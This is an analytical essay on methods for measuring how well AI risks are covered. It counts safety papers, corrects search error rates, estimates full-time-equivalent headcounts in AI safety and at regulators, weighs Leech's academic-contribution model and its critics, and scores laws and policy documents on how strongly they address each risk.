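The team also scored each safety paper on a seven-point rubric for how centrally it addresses safety. A reviewer can use the scores to drop papers that mention safety only in passing. But a paper can be entirely about safety and still do little about the risk in question, so someone still has to read it to decide whether it reduces that risk. The team wanted to score relevance to existential risk too, but found that language models judge this poorly and that people sometimes disagree about it. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since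 2020*, another database from 2026, includes a model's ratings of papers for novelty and applicability, but advises readers not to put much stock in them.

### Work outside the dedicated field

The same team searched the safety papers' affiliations and acknowledgements for a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a link to one of them. In 2026, 150 of the 954 papers with available full text (16%) had one. The team estimates that it missed about 10% of affiliations, and correcting for that would raise the share to about 17%.

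A funder who measured AI safety research by counting only papers from dedicated organisations would miss about five-sixths of the safety papers at these conferences. ETO's *AI safety* page, which uses a broader definition, also shows a lot of work at universities, with 646 articles from Carnegie Mellon and 588 from Tsinghua between 2019 and 2024.

The 804 papers from 2026 with no known link to a safety organisation count for more than the 150 linked papers unless the relevance discount is above 81%. A high discount may be right for adversarial robustness, as it may be for NSF's robustness grants. The team has published its data, so a reviewer could check how many of the 804 papers concern a particular risk.

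The 804 papers presumably come mostly from machine learning researchers, who publish at their own conferences. The papers support the claim that mainstream machine learning researchers now do a good deal of interpretability research, but they provide almost no evidence about whether economists or biosecurity experts are working on AI.

Reviewers can also use acknowledgements to check funding totals. Open Philanthropy is acknowledged in 120 of the safety papers, and the next most common philanthropic funder, the Long-Term Future Fund, in only 10. If a foundation claims to have funded a large programme on a risk but isn't acknowledged in any papers on that risk, the reviewer should ask what the money paid for. It may have paid for something other than papers, or the papers may not be published yet.

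### When the topic is rare

When a topic is rare, wrongly flagged items can outnumber relevant ones in a count of papers, just as they can in a count of grants. Three biorisk papers among 55,794 is an extreme case. If a reviewer uses a language model to identify the biorisk papers, and it wrongly flags one in a thousand irrelevant papers, it will flag about 56 of them. Even if it also finds all three relevant papers, its precision will be 3 ÷ 59, or 5%, and a reviewer who reports the raw count will overstate the amount of work almost twentyfold.

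In general, if a share p of the papers is relevant, the search has recall r, and it wrongly flags a share f of the irrelevant papers, then:

precision = rp ÷ (rp + f(1 − p))

For a rare topic, half of the flagged papers are relevant only when f is about as small as rp. With three relevant papers and perfect recall, the model could wrongly flag only one in about 18,600 irrelevant papers. To show that it was that accurate, someone would have to check about 56,000 irrelevant papers by hand, roughly the whole collection, and find no mistakes.

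The team's own figure can't include 56 false hits, because the model labelled only three papers as biorisk. Sorting papers into subdomains only after picking out the safety papers helped limit false hits. With only 2,328 papers left to sort, an error rate of 0.1% would produce about two. But two false hits out of three would still be a serious error, and the count also misses any biorisk paper that the model failed to recognise as safety work.

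The same problem makes the early years of the trend uncertain. A false-positive rate of 0.1% would account for about three of the nine safety papers in 2019, but only 12 of the 999 in 2026. Without those papers, safety's share would have grown about 37-fold instead of 25-fold.

A reviewer can weed out false hits by reading 59 abstracts in an afternoon, but missed papers are much harder to find. If the search missed three papers, a random sample of 500 unflagged ones would have only about a 3% chance of containing any of them. It is better to ask specialists for a list of papers that any good search should find, then count how many the search returned. If it returned 12 out of 20, its recall is probably around 60%, or lower if the specialists named mostly famous papers.

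Comparing two independent searches gives another estimate. If a keyword search finds 20 relevant papers, a citation search finds 15, and 10 papers appear in both, the total number of relevant papers is probably around 30 (20 × 15 ÷ 10). This estimate tends to be low, because papers that are easy to find one way are often easy to find the other way too.

### Searching a field where it publishes

Even a careful count of machine learning conference papers wouldn't show how much biosecurity experts write about AI, because they rarely submit to those conferences. If they had written 500 papers on AI-assisted bioweapons, ICLR might still have accepted only a few, so finding three conference papers is about equally likely whether or not the field covers the risk. The same goes for AI welfare, which philosophers discuss mostly in their own journals and in books.

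Each adjacent field therefore needs its own search. The reviewer can start with a few papers that specialists consider important, see where those papers appeared, and trace both the works they cite and the works that cite them. In biosecurity, this would lead to think-tank reports and journals such as *Health Security*, while in economics it would lead to working papers from the National Bureau of Economic Research. The papers found this way will also supply the field's terms for a keyword search.

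As with grants, some of the most useful work may not mention AI. A paper on how DNA suppliers should screen their orders could do more to stop an AI-assisted attack than a paper with "AI" in the title. A similar problem occurred in medicine. A specialist catalogue filed one arthritis drug under a different heading from the rest of its family, and one of the searches that Bascur and colleagues reran appears to have missed at least one relevant paper as a result.

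Large databases don't solve the venue problem on their own, because someone has decided what belongs in each category. ETO's definition of AI safety excludes normative arguments about ethics, most policy research, and anything about AI's indirect effects on society. ETO gives the example of an article on how widespread use of AI might eventually destabilise certain types of government, which would not count. That topic is close to the risk that people who no longer work will lose their political power. A reviewer who searched ETO's AI safety data for this risk would find very little, however much political scientists had written about it.

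Some records also contain too little information to classify. About half of the 280 million items in the database that ETO uses have no abstract. ETO warns that coverage of the most recent two years may be incomplete, and the database leaves out many articles in Chinese journals and all unreleased research. Secrecy is a particular problem in biosecurity, where researchers sometimes withhold results that could help an attacker.

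### Risks missing from generative AI research

Publication counts can also show which risks a group of researchers has neglected. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, collected 9,439 papers on generative AI published between January 2020 and March 2025 by five companies and six American universities. They searched for words such as "safety", "bias" and "evaluation", then had a language model check the results. About a third of the papers found by the keyword search passed the check, leaving 1,178 on safety and reliability.

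The companies worked mostly on alignment and on testing models, usually before release. Universities did most of the research on ethics and bias. To find out who studied the harms that AI products cause once people use them, the team searched all the generative AI papers for keywords in eight areas. They credited each institution with its share of each paper's authors, so the numbers below are smaller than a plain count of papers.

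| Area | University papers | Company papers | Share that is safety research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 53 | 9 | 26% |
| Misinformation | 53 | 8 | 38% |
| Finance | 36 | 9 | 18% |
| Accuracy | 28 | 24 | 55% |
| Effects on behaviour | 16 | 6 | 38% |
| Advertising and hiring | 16 | 5 | 28% |
| Disclosure and auditing | 15 | 7 | 85% |
| Copyright | 3 | 2 | 94% |

Only 6% of the university papers and 4% of the company papers fell into any of these areas. None dealt with people becoming addicted to AI systems or forming relationships with them. The whole database contained four papers on moderation and filtering, which companies rely on to keep their products safe.

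The gap looks even wider in the last column. A paper counted under medicine if it mentioned hospitals, clinicians or health insurance, whether or not it was about risk. Only 26% of the 62 medical papers, or about 16, were safety research. In finance, there were about eight safety research papers in more than five years.

The search terms were narrow. The list for behaviour included "addictive", "persuasive" and "sycophancy", but not "companion", "attachment" or "dependence", so the search could have missed papers on people who fall in love with chatbots. The sample also covers only eleven institutions, and psychologists elsewhere may well be working on this subject. Strauss and colleagues provide good evidence that leading AI researchers had published little on these harms by early 2025, but checking whether psychologists cover them would require a separate search.

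Published papers also can't show what companies do in private. Companies have detailed records of how people use their products, and Strauss and colleagues argue that fear of lawsuits and competition gives them reasons not to share those records. A count of papers can't distinguish a company that does no research on addictive chatbots from one that does the research but never releases it, though the difference matters little in practice to outsiders who need the results.

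Counting citations instead of papers adds another weakness, because a few famous papers can dominate the total. OpenAI's papers in the sample had 17,709 citations, but the sample lacked the main version of one of the company's best-known papers, on training language models to follow instructions. That version had about 13,000 citations, enough to raise OpenAI's total by almost three-quarters. The researchers also had to collect Anthropic's papers from the company's website, because OpenAlex, their main database, contained none.

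### Classifying by title alone

Classifying papers by title is quicker, but it is often hard to tell a paper's purpose from its title. Finke (2026), in *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's publications index. He gave each title to a language model, which estimated the probability that the work was about safety, capabilities or something else. Safety's share appeared to fall over time at Anthropic, rise at OpenAI and rise slightly at DeepMind.

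Readers soon pointed out problems with the sources. The count had left out Anthropic's separate alignment blog, where the company publishes much of its safety work, and Finke said he would probably have to make a new version. DeepMind publishes a lot of scientific research unrelated to its language models, which lowers its safety share. Another reader objected that companies rarely publish the research that makes their best models more capable, so the published share is weak evidence of how they divide their staff's time. Finke himself had called the link between the count and the question he cared about "dubious".

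Even with better data, titles would be a poor guide to a paper's category. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping technical safety research at AI companies*, also had a language model sort company papers, but they reviewed its categories and changed some of them. They put a paper about "discovering agents" under designing AI to be safe and one about "prover-verifier games" under improving human feedback, categories that few people would guess from the titles.

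Finke's count can also miss papers, because he counted a title as safety work only if the model gave it at least a 50% chance of being about safety. If the model gives ten titles a 40% chance each, this method counts none of them. Adding up the probabilities would give four, which is probably close to the true number if the model's estimates are well calibrated. Vague titles are the most likely to get middling probabilities, so the cutoff affects them most.

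### Papers that do not reach the people who need them

Even a perfect count would include papers that nobody who could reduce the risk has read. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller studied how separate AI safety research is from AI ethics research. They searched 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, then used a language model to remove irrelevant results, leaving 6,442 papers. They then looked at who had written papers together.

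They found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within safety or within ethics. Researchers from the two communities were also further apart in the network than chance would predict. Only 16.9% of pairs of one safety researcher and one ethics researcher were within five steps of each other, where a step links two people who have written a paper together. With the labels shuffled at random, the figure would have been 21.5%.

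The divide is probably real, but the 83.1% overstates it. Among authors with at least two papers, 51% had used keywords from both lists. The reported percentages don't include a mixed group, so the calculation must have either left these authors out or assigned each of them to one side. The method also creates some of the separation. It labels authors by the keywords in their papers, and coauthors share a paper, which makes their labels more likely to match. Shuffling the labels removes this link, so a comparison with shuffled networks can't show how much of the separation the link caused.

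Researchers can also share ideas without writing papers together. Roytburg and Miller acknowledge that researchers may read and cite people they never work with. People who change jobs take their knowledge with them. Strauss and colleagues found surprisingly few papers written jointly by the companies and universities they studied, but they note that academics often move to company laboratories and back.

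Research that stays inside its own community may still count as coverage, depending on who has to act. If ethicists show that a hiring system discriminates and a regulator uses their findings to ban it, they have reduced the harm, even if no AI safety researcher knows of their work. But if the remedy is a change in how companies train their models, and nobody who trains models knows about the research, it hasn't reduced the risk. The reviewer should name the people who would have to use the research and look for signs that they have, such as citations in technical standards and companies' safety reports, and should count laws separately.

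Unused work still has some value, because someone may pick it up later. It also changes what a funder should pay for. Suppose economists have written 40 good papers on how to share income in a world without paid work, and no finance ministry has read them. A funder who only counted papers would think the risk is covered. One who looked only at their use would think it is neglected and might pay for a 41st paper, when it would probably do more good to hire someone to turn the existing 40 into a proposal that a ministry could adopt.

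## Counting people and discounting those who work on something else

Some people who work on a risk, such as a regulator's technical staff or a company's safety team, publish little and appear in no grant database. A headcount can include them, but the analyst still has to decide how much of each person's work bears on the risk. That decision can change the total more than any counting error.

The standard unit is the full-time equivalent (FTE), which is the working time of one full-time person. Five economists who each spend one day a week on a risk add up to one FTE, so counting them as five people would overstate the effort fivefold.

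### How analysts count a field

The simplest method is to list organisations and add up their staff. Most organisations publish a staff page, so the count is easy to update. The count leaves out people who work on the risk elsewhere, and it includes staff who work on other things unless the analyst guesses what share to count.

Analysts can also list authors. The list will include academics wherever they work, but not managers, policy staff or researchers whose employers keep their work private. It also counts a hobbyist with one essay the same as someone who has worked on the problem full-time for years.

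Analysts can survey people about how they divide their week instead of guessing. But a survey reaches only people who see themselves as part of the field or whom the organisers already know. Gavin Leech, who tried to estimate the size of the AI safety field as a PhD student, had several times met academics who were interested in the subject but had left no public sign of it.

Leech (2020), in *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, collected four counts of the field:

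| List | People | What distorts the number |
|---|---|---|
| Authors of posts on the Alignment Forum, a research site, since late 2018 | 94, of whom Leech knew 37 to be full-time | Leaves out people who publish elsewhere |
| AI researchers in a 2019 review of the field's papers by the blogger Larks | About 110 | Covers only people who published that year |
| Members of an AI safety discussion group run by 80,000 Hours | 400 | Almost all are junior |
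| AI Watch, a database by Issa Rice | 778 | Includes inactive people and people who work on other risks |

The highest figure is 21 times the number of full-time Forum authors. Counting full-time equivalents (FTEs) instead of people removes some of the difference. If the other 57 Forum authors each gave a fifth of their time to safety, the 94 authors would amount to about 48 FTEs.

The headcount for an adjacent field also has to be converted to full-time equivalents (FTEs), usually with less information. For example, a reviewer might find 60 economists who have written about a world with little paid work, and ask each of them how much of the past year they spent on the subject. If 30 reply, with an average of 15%, they add up to 4.5 FTEs. The total for all 60 is 9 FTEs if the other 30 spent as much time on it, but only 4.5 if they didn't reply because they have moved on to other subjects.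 The reviewer should report both figures.

### AI safety's own headcount

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) estimates that about 1,100 full-time equivalents (FTEs) worked on AI safety in 2025, with about 600 in technical research and about 500 in policy, governance and advocacy. Its estimate for 2022 is 400 FTEs, of which 300 were technical. For each organisation, McAleese looked at the staff page, LinkedIn and recent output, then made what he calls "an intuitive guess".

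Some of that growth could reflect a longer list of organisations instead of a larger field. McAleese's table gives the year each organisation began, which allows a rough check. Organisations that began in 2023 or later have 243 of the 604 technical FTEs. The technical total rose by about 300, so these organisations account for around four-fifths of the increase, and most of the growth is probably real.

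McAleese's figures for earlier years are less reliable because he assumed that every organisation had always been its present size. This gives Google DeepMind 30 safety researchers in 2010, the year it was founded. His chart showed about 50 people working on the problem for 2015, but one reader remembered at most 30 anywhere that year, and McAleese agreed that his number was too high.

Other readers thought the 2025 figure was too low. One said dozens of organisations were missing. An academic objected that many people who work on safety at universities don't use the label, and suggested describing the figure as the number of people at AI safety organisations. McAleese accepted that the figure was only a proxy for the size of the field. Another reader noticed that he kept revising his estimates for past years upwards, and inferred that the true total might be 50% to 100% higher. That would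 mean about 900 to 1,200 technical FTEs, although McAleese explained that some of the revisions were due to his change of method.

A wider definition would add many more people. Over 300 researchers now list AI governance as an interest on Google Scholar, up from 45 in 2022. About five-sixths of the 2026 safety papers at the leading machine learning conferences had no known link to the dedicated field. Counting everyone who does some technical safety research could therefore give a total several times McAleese's 600, though many of the extra people would spend only part of their time on it.

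The list also overcounts in places. McAleese credited the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge with 25 FTEs, but a researcher there said that perhaps a quarter of its work concerned the governance of transformative AI. Correcting that entry would remove about 19 of the 500 non-technical FTEs. An earlier version counted one organisation twice, once at 10 FTEs and once at 40.

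The weakest entries may be those for the large AI companies. McAleese put Anthropic at 40 technical FTEs, Google DeepMind at 30 and OpenAI at 15, based partly on their published research. A reader thought DeepMind's team had more than 40. McAleese acknowledged that many other employees might sometimes work on safety, which would raise these numbers considerably.

### Staff at public bodies

Staff at public bodies need a separate count because they may have powers that outside researchers lack. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to investigate providers of general-purpose AI models, order corrective measures and impose fines (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). A month of an investigator's time might reduce a risk more than a month of research, so an analyst may have reason to give some officials more weight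 than their FTE.

The Commission's AI Office enforces these rules, but its size depends on which staff one counts. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counts 36 people in the unit that evaluates models. The Swedish news report *EU blir världens AI-polis* (Dagens PS) puts the whole office at about 145 people, of whom about 35 supervise the most powerful models, and says this supervision will probably need more than 150. AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reports that the office is adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. Those 38 could be new staff or largely the same team that Stan counted. An analyst could reasonably arrive at 36 or 145 people, or at 74 or 183 by adding the 38.

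Someone checking a particular risk should start from the 36 people and ask how they divide their time. The Commission's list of systemic risks includes chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyber offence, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. An even split would leave about seven people for each of these five. The real split may be uneven. Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, has urged the Commission not to put all its enforcement resources into cybersecurity and loss of control.

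The UK's AI Security Institute tests advanced models and has access agreements with the major developers. It has grown to more than 100 technical staff, according to the 2025–26 annual report of DSIT, its parent department. The institute gives the same figure but lists its policy, operations and strategy teams separately, so its full staff must be larger. McAleese had counted 75 FTEs there, 50 of them technical. Changing the 50 to 100 would raise his total for technical staff across all organisations by about 8%.

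Budgets are a poor substitute for staff numbers. Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion column, puts the institute's budget at about £66 million a year and its American counterpart's at $10 million. Dividing £66 million by 100 technical staff gives £660,000 each, far more than a typical salary, so much of the money must pay for other things. In October 2026 the British government promised the institute another £120 million, according to AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, but an analyst can't work out from that figure how many researchers the institute will hire.

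Staff numbers also may not reflect disruption. In July 2026 a new British government decided to disband DSIT and move its work into a larger department. Lionel Tarassenko, a member of the House of Lords, expected the change to take twelve months, which he called "an eternity in AI", according to Computer Weekly. The institute could keep all its staff through that year and still get less done.

### Leech's argument about academics

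All these counts cover people whose job is AI safety or AI regulation. Leech argued that they leave out academics who work on related subjects for other reasons, and that these academics make a contribution of at least the same order of magnitude. He was confident that this contribution was notable but had little confidence in his particular estimates.

The argument depends on two overlaps. Some research that makes AI more capable also makes current systems safer, because a system that fails whenever its input is noisy is both unsafe and less useful. Some research on current systems will also help people control much more advanced ones. Leech's clearest example is transparency research, in which people try to find out what a trained system has learned. The researcher Evan Hubinger had summarised eleven proposals for aligning advanced AI (making it act in line with human goals), and transparency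 research was a core part of six of them. Even if only a small share of academic research on current systems helps with advanced ones, the field is so large that the total could be substantial.

Leech estimated that 84,000 to 103,000 academic computer scientists were working on AI. To find the part of their work that helps with controlling advanced AI, he used this formula:

SR = (C × CS × SL) + (S × SL)

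- SR is the safety-relevant share of academic AI research.
- C is the share of AI research that makes systems more capable.
- S is the share that works on short-term safety, meaning the safety of current systems.
- CS is the share of capabilities research that overlaps with short-term safety.
- SL is the share of short-term safety research that overlaps with long-term safety, meaning the control of much more advanced systems.

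The first product represents capabilities research that incidentally helps with long-term safety, and the second represents short-term safety research that does the same. Multiplying SR by the size of the field gives the number of relevant academics.

To keep his estimate conservative, Leech then applied an 80% relevance discount, which he considered very high, and left out industry, social scientists and the academic centres best known for AI safety. He also ignored some advantages of academia, such as experienced supervisors, influence on policy and access to government money.

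### A worked example

The following inputs are illustrative. Of 90,000 academics' research on AI, 80% is on capabilities (C = 0.8) and 5% is on short-term safety (S = 0.05), and each overlap is 10% (CS = SL = 0.1). Then:

SR = (0.8 × 0.1 × 0.1) + (0.05 × 0.1) = 0.008 + 0.005 = 0.013

That makes 1,170 relevant academics, or the equivalent of 234 dedicated researchers after the 80% discount. The dedicated field had about 110 researchers in Larks's review, so with these inputs academia contributes about twice as much. If only 1% of short-term safety research carries over to advanced systems, the academic total falls from 234 to 23, about a fifth of the dedicated field.

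| Change to the example | Relevant academics | After the discount |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,170 | 234 |
| Field of 84,000 | 1,092 | 218 |
| Field of 103,000 | 1,339 | 268 |
| S = 0.02 | 900 | 180 |
| CS = 0.01 | 522 | 104 |
| SL = 0.01 | 117 | 23 |
| SL = 0.5 | 5,850 | 1,170 |
| Discount of 96% | 1,170 | 47 |

The inputs that analysts can measure have the least effect on the result. Varying the size of the field across Leech's whole range changes the result by less than 15% in either direction. Lowering S to 0.02, close to the Emerging Technology Observatory's estimate of safety's share of AI research, reduces the result by less than a quarter. SL matters most because it appears in both products, so the result is proportional to it. Nobody has measured SL, and people who disagree about how advanced AI will work could defend very different values.

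SL and the discount are also hard to separate. SL reflects how much research is relevant, and the discount reflects how much less that research achieves because its authors were aiming at something else. An SL of 0.1 with a 90% discount gives the same result as an SL of 0.05 with an 80% discount. An analyst who doubts that academic research will help should choose one of the two numbers to adjust, since adjusting both would count the doubt twice.

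A relevance discount therefore means little unless the analyst says which group it applies to. In the example, the discount is 80% for the 1,170 relevant academics, 98% for the 11,700 people they are drawn from, whose work bears on short-term safety, and 99.7% for all 90,000 academics. Two analysts using the same model could quote different figures and appear to disagree.

The 90,000 is a headcount, and academics also teach, sit on committees and apply for grants. If they spend half their time on research, the 234 becomes 117 full-time equivalents, about the same as the dedicated field if all 110 of its researchers are full-time.

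Different sources can also place the same researchers inside or outside the dedicated field. Leech's example of academic work outside it was Stanford's Center for AI Safety, which worked on many relevant topics without mentioning advanced AI or alignment. McAleese later listed the same centre as a technical safety organisation with 20 FTEs. Adding Leech's academics to McAleese's total could therefore count such people twice.

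### What Leech's readers disputed

Several readers of Leech's essay thought that an 80% discount was too small. A reader named Buck thought there was about a 30% chance that Leech was roughly right about the two groups' relative contributions. Buck thought that alignment probably needs focused attention, and that people trying to do something else will probably not help much with some of its core problems.

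Buck also saw a conflict between Leech's estimate and his examples. To check his model, Leech had named nine useful academic contributions from about two decades, including adversarial training, in which researchers train a system on inputs designed to fool it. He had also named two ideas that the dedicated field produced in 2019 alone, and he considered both more significant than the nine. At those rates, the dedicated field produces about 80% of the notable ideas. Leech replied that he had listed the academic contributions he knew of, without searching systematically.

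Another reader, who signed as Vojta, asked how much less researchers contribute when they work on a relevant topic without knowing about the danger. Vojta thought the loss might be only 10% but would not have been too surprised by 98%. The 1,170 academics in the example would count as 1,053 dedicated researchers with a 10% discount and 23 with a 98% discount. Vojta took this as a reason to talk to academics about the risk. If that reduced their discount from 98% to 80%, it would multiply their contribution by ten, possibly at a much lower cost than hiring new people.

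A discount can exceed 100%. One reader argued that most mainstream AI research either favours capabilities over safety or doesn't affect the balance between them. In the worked example, 720 of the 1,170 relevant academics come from capabilities research. If their work speeds up the arrival of dangerous systems more than it helps people control them, the analyst should subtract it from the total.

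Evidence about particular subfields could narrow the range. Dan, a reader who was helping hospitals use AI in radiology, believed that at least 90% of research on explaining AI decisions did very little to show how models work internally. He cited experiments by Hase and colleagues in which popular explanation methods did little to help people predict what a model would do. This is a problem for Leech because transparency was his clearest example of overlap. Dan also thought Leech had missed a lot of work in industry, where companies that want to sell AI systems have strong reasons to make them reliable. Leech had put industry research at about a tenth of academic research by number of papers, but companies do not publish everything.

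A single total can also hide a neglected subfield. One reader pointed out that neglecting an area does little harm if another can replace it, but a lot of harm if safety requires both. If controlling advanced AI requires systems that are robust and have the right goals, a thousand extra people working on robustness will not make up for having nobody working on goals. A reviewer should therefore run the model separately for each kind of work that the risk requires.

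The remaining objections would apply even if Leech's numbers were right. One reader said that almost any problem has a large field near it. Thousands of academics study animals, and some of their research is relevant to which animals can suffer, but it would be odd to conclude from that that animal welfare is not neglected.

Ben Todd of 80,000 Hours added that indirect effort should lower a problem's priority only if the problem gets more of it than others do. If indirect effort triples the total for every problem, the ranking stays the same. But if one problem has 110 dedicated researchers and another has 500, and the value of more work on a problem is inversely proportional to the effort it already gets, then work on the first is worth about 4.5 times as much, other things being equal. If the first problem also gets the equivalent of 234 researchers from academia and the second gets none,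 the advantage falls to about 1.5 times. Todd expected indirect effort to matter most for problems that look very small, so counting it might narrow the gap between AI safety and climate change without changing how AI safety compares with other tiny fields.

Leech accepted that indirect effort would not change the ranking if it were uniform, but he thought the absolute amount still mattered because people planning their work need to know whether thousands of academics are about to join them. He did not think his estimate should lower the priority of AI safety, which he still considered highly neglected relative to its importance.

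### The discount implied by a 70% share

Buck proposed working backwards, by first judging how much of the total value each group had produced. Buck's own guess was that the dedicated field did about 70% of the value-weighted work, which would imply a discount much higher than 80%. If D is the number of dedicated researchers, A is the number of relevant academics and v is the dedicated field's share of the value, then:

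discount = 1 − (D ÷ A) × (1 − v) ÷ v

With D = 110, A = 1,170 and v = 0.7, the academics together are worth about 47 dedicated researchers, a discount of about 96%.

That result depends on the headcounts as much as on the 70%. Counting only the 37 full-time authors from the Alignment Forum gives a discount of almost 99%, and counting the 400 members of the 80,000 Hours group gives 85%. Lowering SL to 0.01 leaves 117 relevant academics and reduces the discount to 60%. With an SL of about 0.02, Leech's 80% discount and Buck's 70% share are both correct. So the two may disagree more about how many academics do relevant work than about how productive academics are.

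The 70% was itself an impression. Leech said of the essay that "the numbers are wrong and the argument is sound". He agreed that value was a better measure than headcount and asked whether anyone had reviewed past contributions to alignment. He later commented that his model would be much more useful if someone replaced the headcounts with any measure of productivity on the real problem.

A funder could not decide what to do next from a historical share alone, either. Another reader distinguished general improvements to a field, such as better tools and methods, from work on the problem itself. AI safety has already benefited greatly from general progress in machine learning, but each further advance may help less if the hardest problems are outside what that field mainly studies. On that view, the discount on the next academic is higher than the average discount on earlier ones.

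### What the model can establish

In Leech's model, a count of dedicated staff can miss a large part of the relevant effort, but the model does not prove that this has happened. Leech noted that the relevance of academic work would be near zero if short-term and long-term safety are separate problems and solving one barely helps with the other. His lower bound holds only if some of the research carries over.

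The model is also too uncertain to show that academics have long-term AI safety covered. Changing SL from 0.01 to 0.5 raises their estimated contribution from a fifth of the dedicated field's to more than ten times as much. A funder who gave AI safety lower priority because of the higher estimate would be relying on a guess about SL.

Counting people can be more useful for refuting a coverage claim than for supporting one. Suppose a country has 8,000 labour and public-finance economists, 5% of their research concerns AI, and 2% of that research considers the loss of most paid work. That amounts to eight people. A reviewer who thinks the risk needs at least 50 people can reject the coverage claim without knowing the relevance discount, because a discount can only lower the number. The reviewer would find the two shares by counting and reading papers, which is much easier than estimating how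 far research on current systems will apply to future ones.

Where the discount matters, a reviewer can calculate how high the unknown input would have to be. With the illustrative inputs and an 80% discount, academics match the 110 dedicated researchers when SL is about 4.7%. To estimate SL, the reviewer could ask specialists to read a random sample of 300 short-term safety papers and pick out those that would help control a much more advanced system. At an 80% discount, the break-even number is about 14 papers, so academics would exceed the dedicated researchers if the specialists picked 30. At 96%, the break-even number is about 70, so 30 would be far too few.

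## Counting laws and policy documents

When someone says that regulators are already handling an AI risk, a reviewer can check by looking for laws, standards and official guidance that address it. These documents are stronger evidence than papers because the bodies that issue them can often make companies and agencies act. But many only name a risk, and many never take effect, so a reviewer needs to record what each document requires as well as what it mentions.

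### A ladder from mention to enforcement

Franklin (2026), in *Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern*, scored policy documents on how strongly they address a risk. A document scores 0 if it never mentions the risk, 1 if it mentions the risk only in a preamble or a statement of principles, 2 if it contains requirements, guidelines or recommended practices for the risk, and 3 if audits, penalties, licences or an oversight body back them up.

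A larger project at MIT and Georgetown uses a shorter scale of no coverage, minimal coverage and good coverage. Minimal coverage means a brief mention without specific measures. Good coverage means measures with clear procedures, usually described in at least a paragraph. Because "good" refers to detail, a detailed voluntary guideline can earn the same score as a detailed law with fines.

| Rung | Example: AI-assisted bioweapons | Franklin | MIT and Georgetown |
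|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | The text never refers to them | 0 | None |
| Mention | The preamble warns of them | 1 | Minimal |
| Provision | DNA suppliers must screen their orders | 2 | Good, if detailed |
| Enforcement | Suppliers who skip the screening lose their licence | 3 | Good, if detailed |
| Use | Inspectors visit suppliers and revoke licences | Not scored | Not scored |

Neither scale includes the last rung, whether anyone applies the law or policy, because the text alone can't show that. There is also no standard for which rung a risk must reach to count as covered by regulators. *Exploring known unknowns in the AI regulatory landscape*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that "regulatory adequacy" has no agreed definition. A reviewer should therefore choose the rung that counts as coverage before reading the documents.

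### The AGORA archive and the MIT map

The documents in the larger project come from AGORA, the AI Governance and Regulatory Archive, which Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) built with researchers at Purdue University. Arnold, Schiff and colleagues explain in *Introducing the AI Governance and Regulatory Archive (AGORA)* that it collects laws, regulations and standards that address AI "directly and substantively". It excludes bills that mention AI only in their introductory findings. This removes many passing mentions of AI, but a document about AI can still mention a particular risk in passing.

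Counts from the archive generally leave out older laws that apply to AI without being about it, such as the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, but include newer guidance on how to apply those laws to AI. The archive also splits very large laws into their AI-related parts, so the annual US defence act can add many documents to a total even though Congress passed it as one law.

*Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (Mylius, Slattery and colleagues, October 2025) describes a pilot that sorted the archive by the 24 risk subdomains of the MIT AI Risk Repository. According to CSET, the team compared five language models with six human reviewers on six documents, chose Claude Sonnet 4.5, and used it to classify more than 950 documents.

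In *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026), CSET announced an update in April that covers over 1,000 documents and adds categories such as legislative status. According to learnbydoingwithsteven's summary of the update, also titled *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, the team also cut its five-point scale to three points because the shorter scale was more reliable.

The most covered risks in the update are security weaknesses in AI systems, governance failure, lack of capability or robustness, loss of privacy, and lack of transparency. The least covered are AI welfare and rights, multi-agent risks, the economic and cultural devaluation of human effort, power centralisation, and environmental harm. The first three of these were also among the least covered in the pilot.

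Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, give the counts for 684 American federal documents, both proposed and enacted, whose last major activity fell between January 2020 and January 2026:

| Risk subdomain | Documents that mention it | Share of the 684 | Documents with good coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security weaknesses in AI systems | 332 | 49% | 73 |
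| Governance failure | 267 | 39% | 107 |
| Lack of capability or robustness | 261 | 38% | 71 |
| Competitive dynamics | 251 | 37% | 41 |
| Loss of privacy | 184 | 27% | 48 |
| Lack of transparency | 163 | 24% | 72 |
| Dangerous capabilities | 123 | 18% | 40 |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 112 | 16% | 48 |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 38 | 6% | 10 |
| Inequality and worse jobs | 36 | 5% | 7 |
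| Power centralisation | 21 | 3% | 1 |
| Devaluation of human effort | 16 | 2% | 0 |
| Multi-agent risks | 9 | 1% | 1 |
| AI welfare and rights | 0 | 0% | 0 |

Counting mentions can give a different answer from counting detailed measures. Competitive dynamics is the risk that developers or states race and release unsafe systems. More than twice as many documents mention it as mention cyberattacks and weapons, but slightly fewer have good coverage of it. Across all 24 subdomains, the model rated 16% of the possible pairs of a document and a risk as having some mention, and fewer than 5% as having good coverage.

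### Faults in the counts

The figure for governance failure is not usable. The category is about rules and oversight that are too weak or too slow to manage AI. A document that sets up an oversight board belongs in it only if it deals with how such oversight might fail. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map* warns that the model did not interpret the category accurately enough to support the conclusion that governance failure is among the most covered risks. Governance failure has more documents with good coverage than any other risk in the table, so a reader who missed the warning could conclude that Congress was paying close attention to failures in its own governance of AI.

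The problem extends beyond one category. The MIT AI Risk Initiative found that the model tends to mark documents as covering a risk when they contain governance-related language. This makes the low counts more trustworthy than the high ones. The true number of documents on multi-agent risks may be lower than the nine counted, and the 332 counted for security could include many that barely deal with it.

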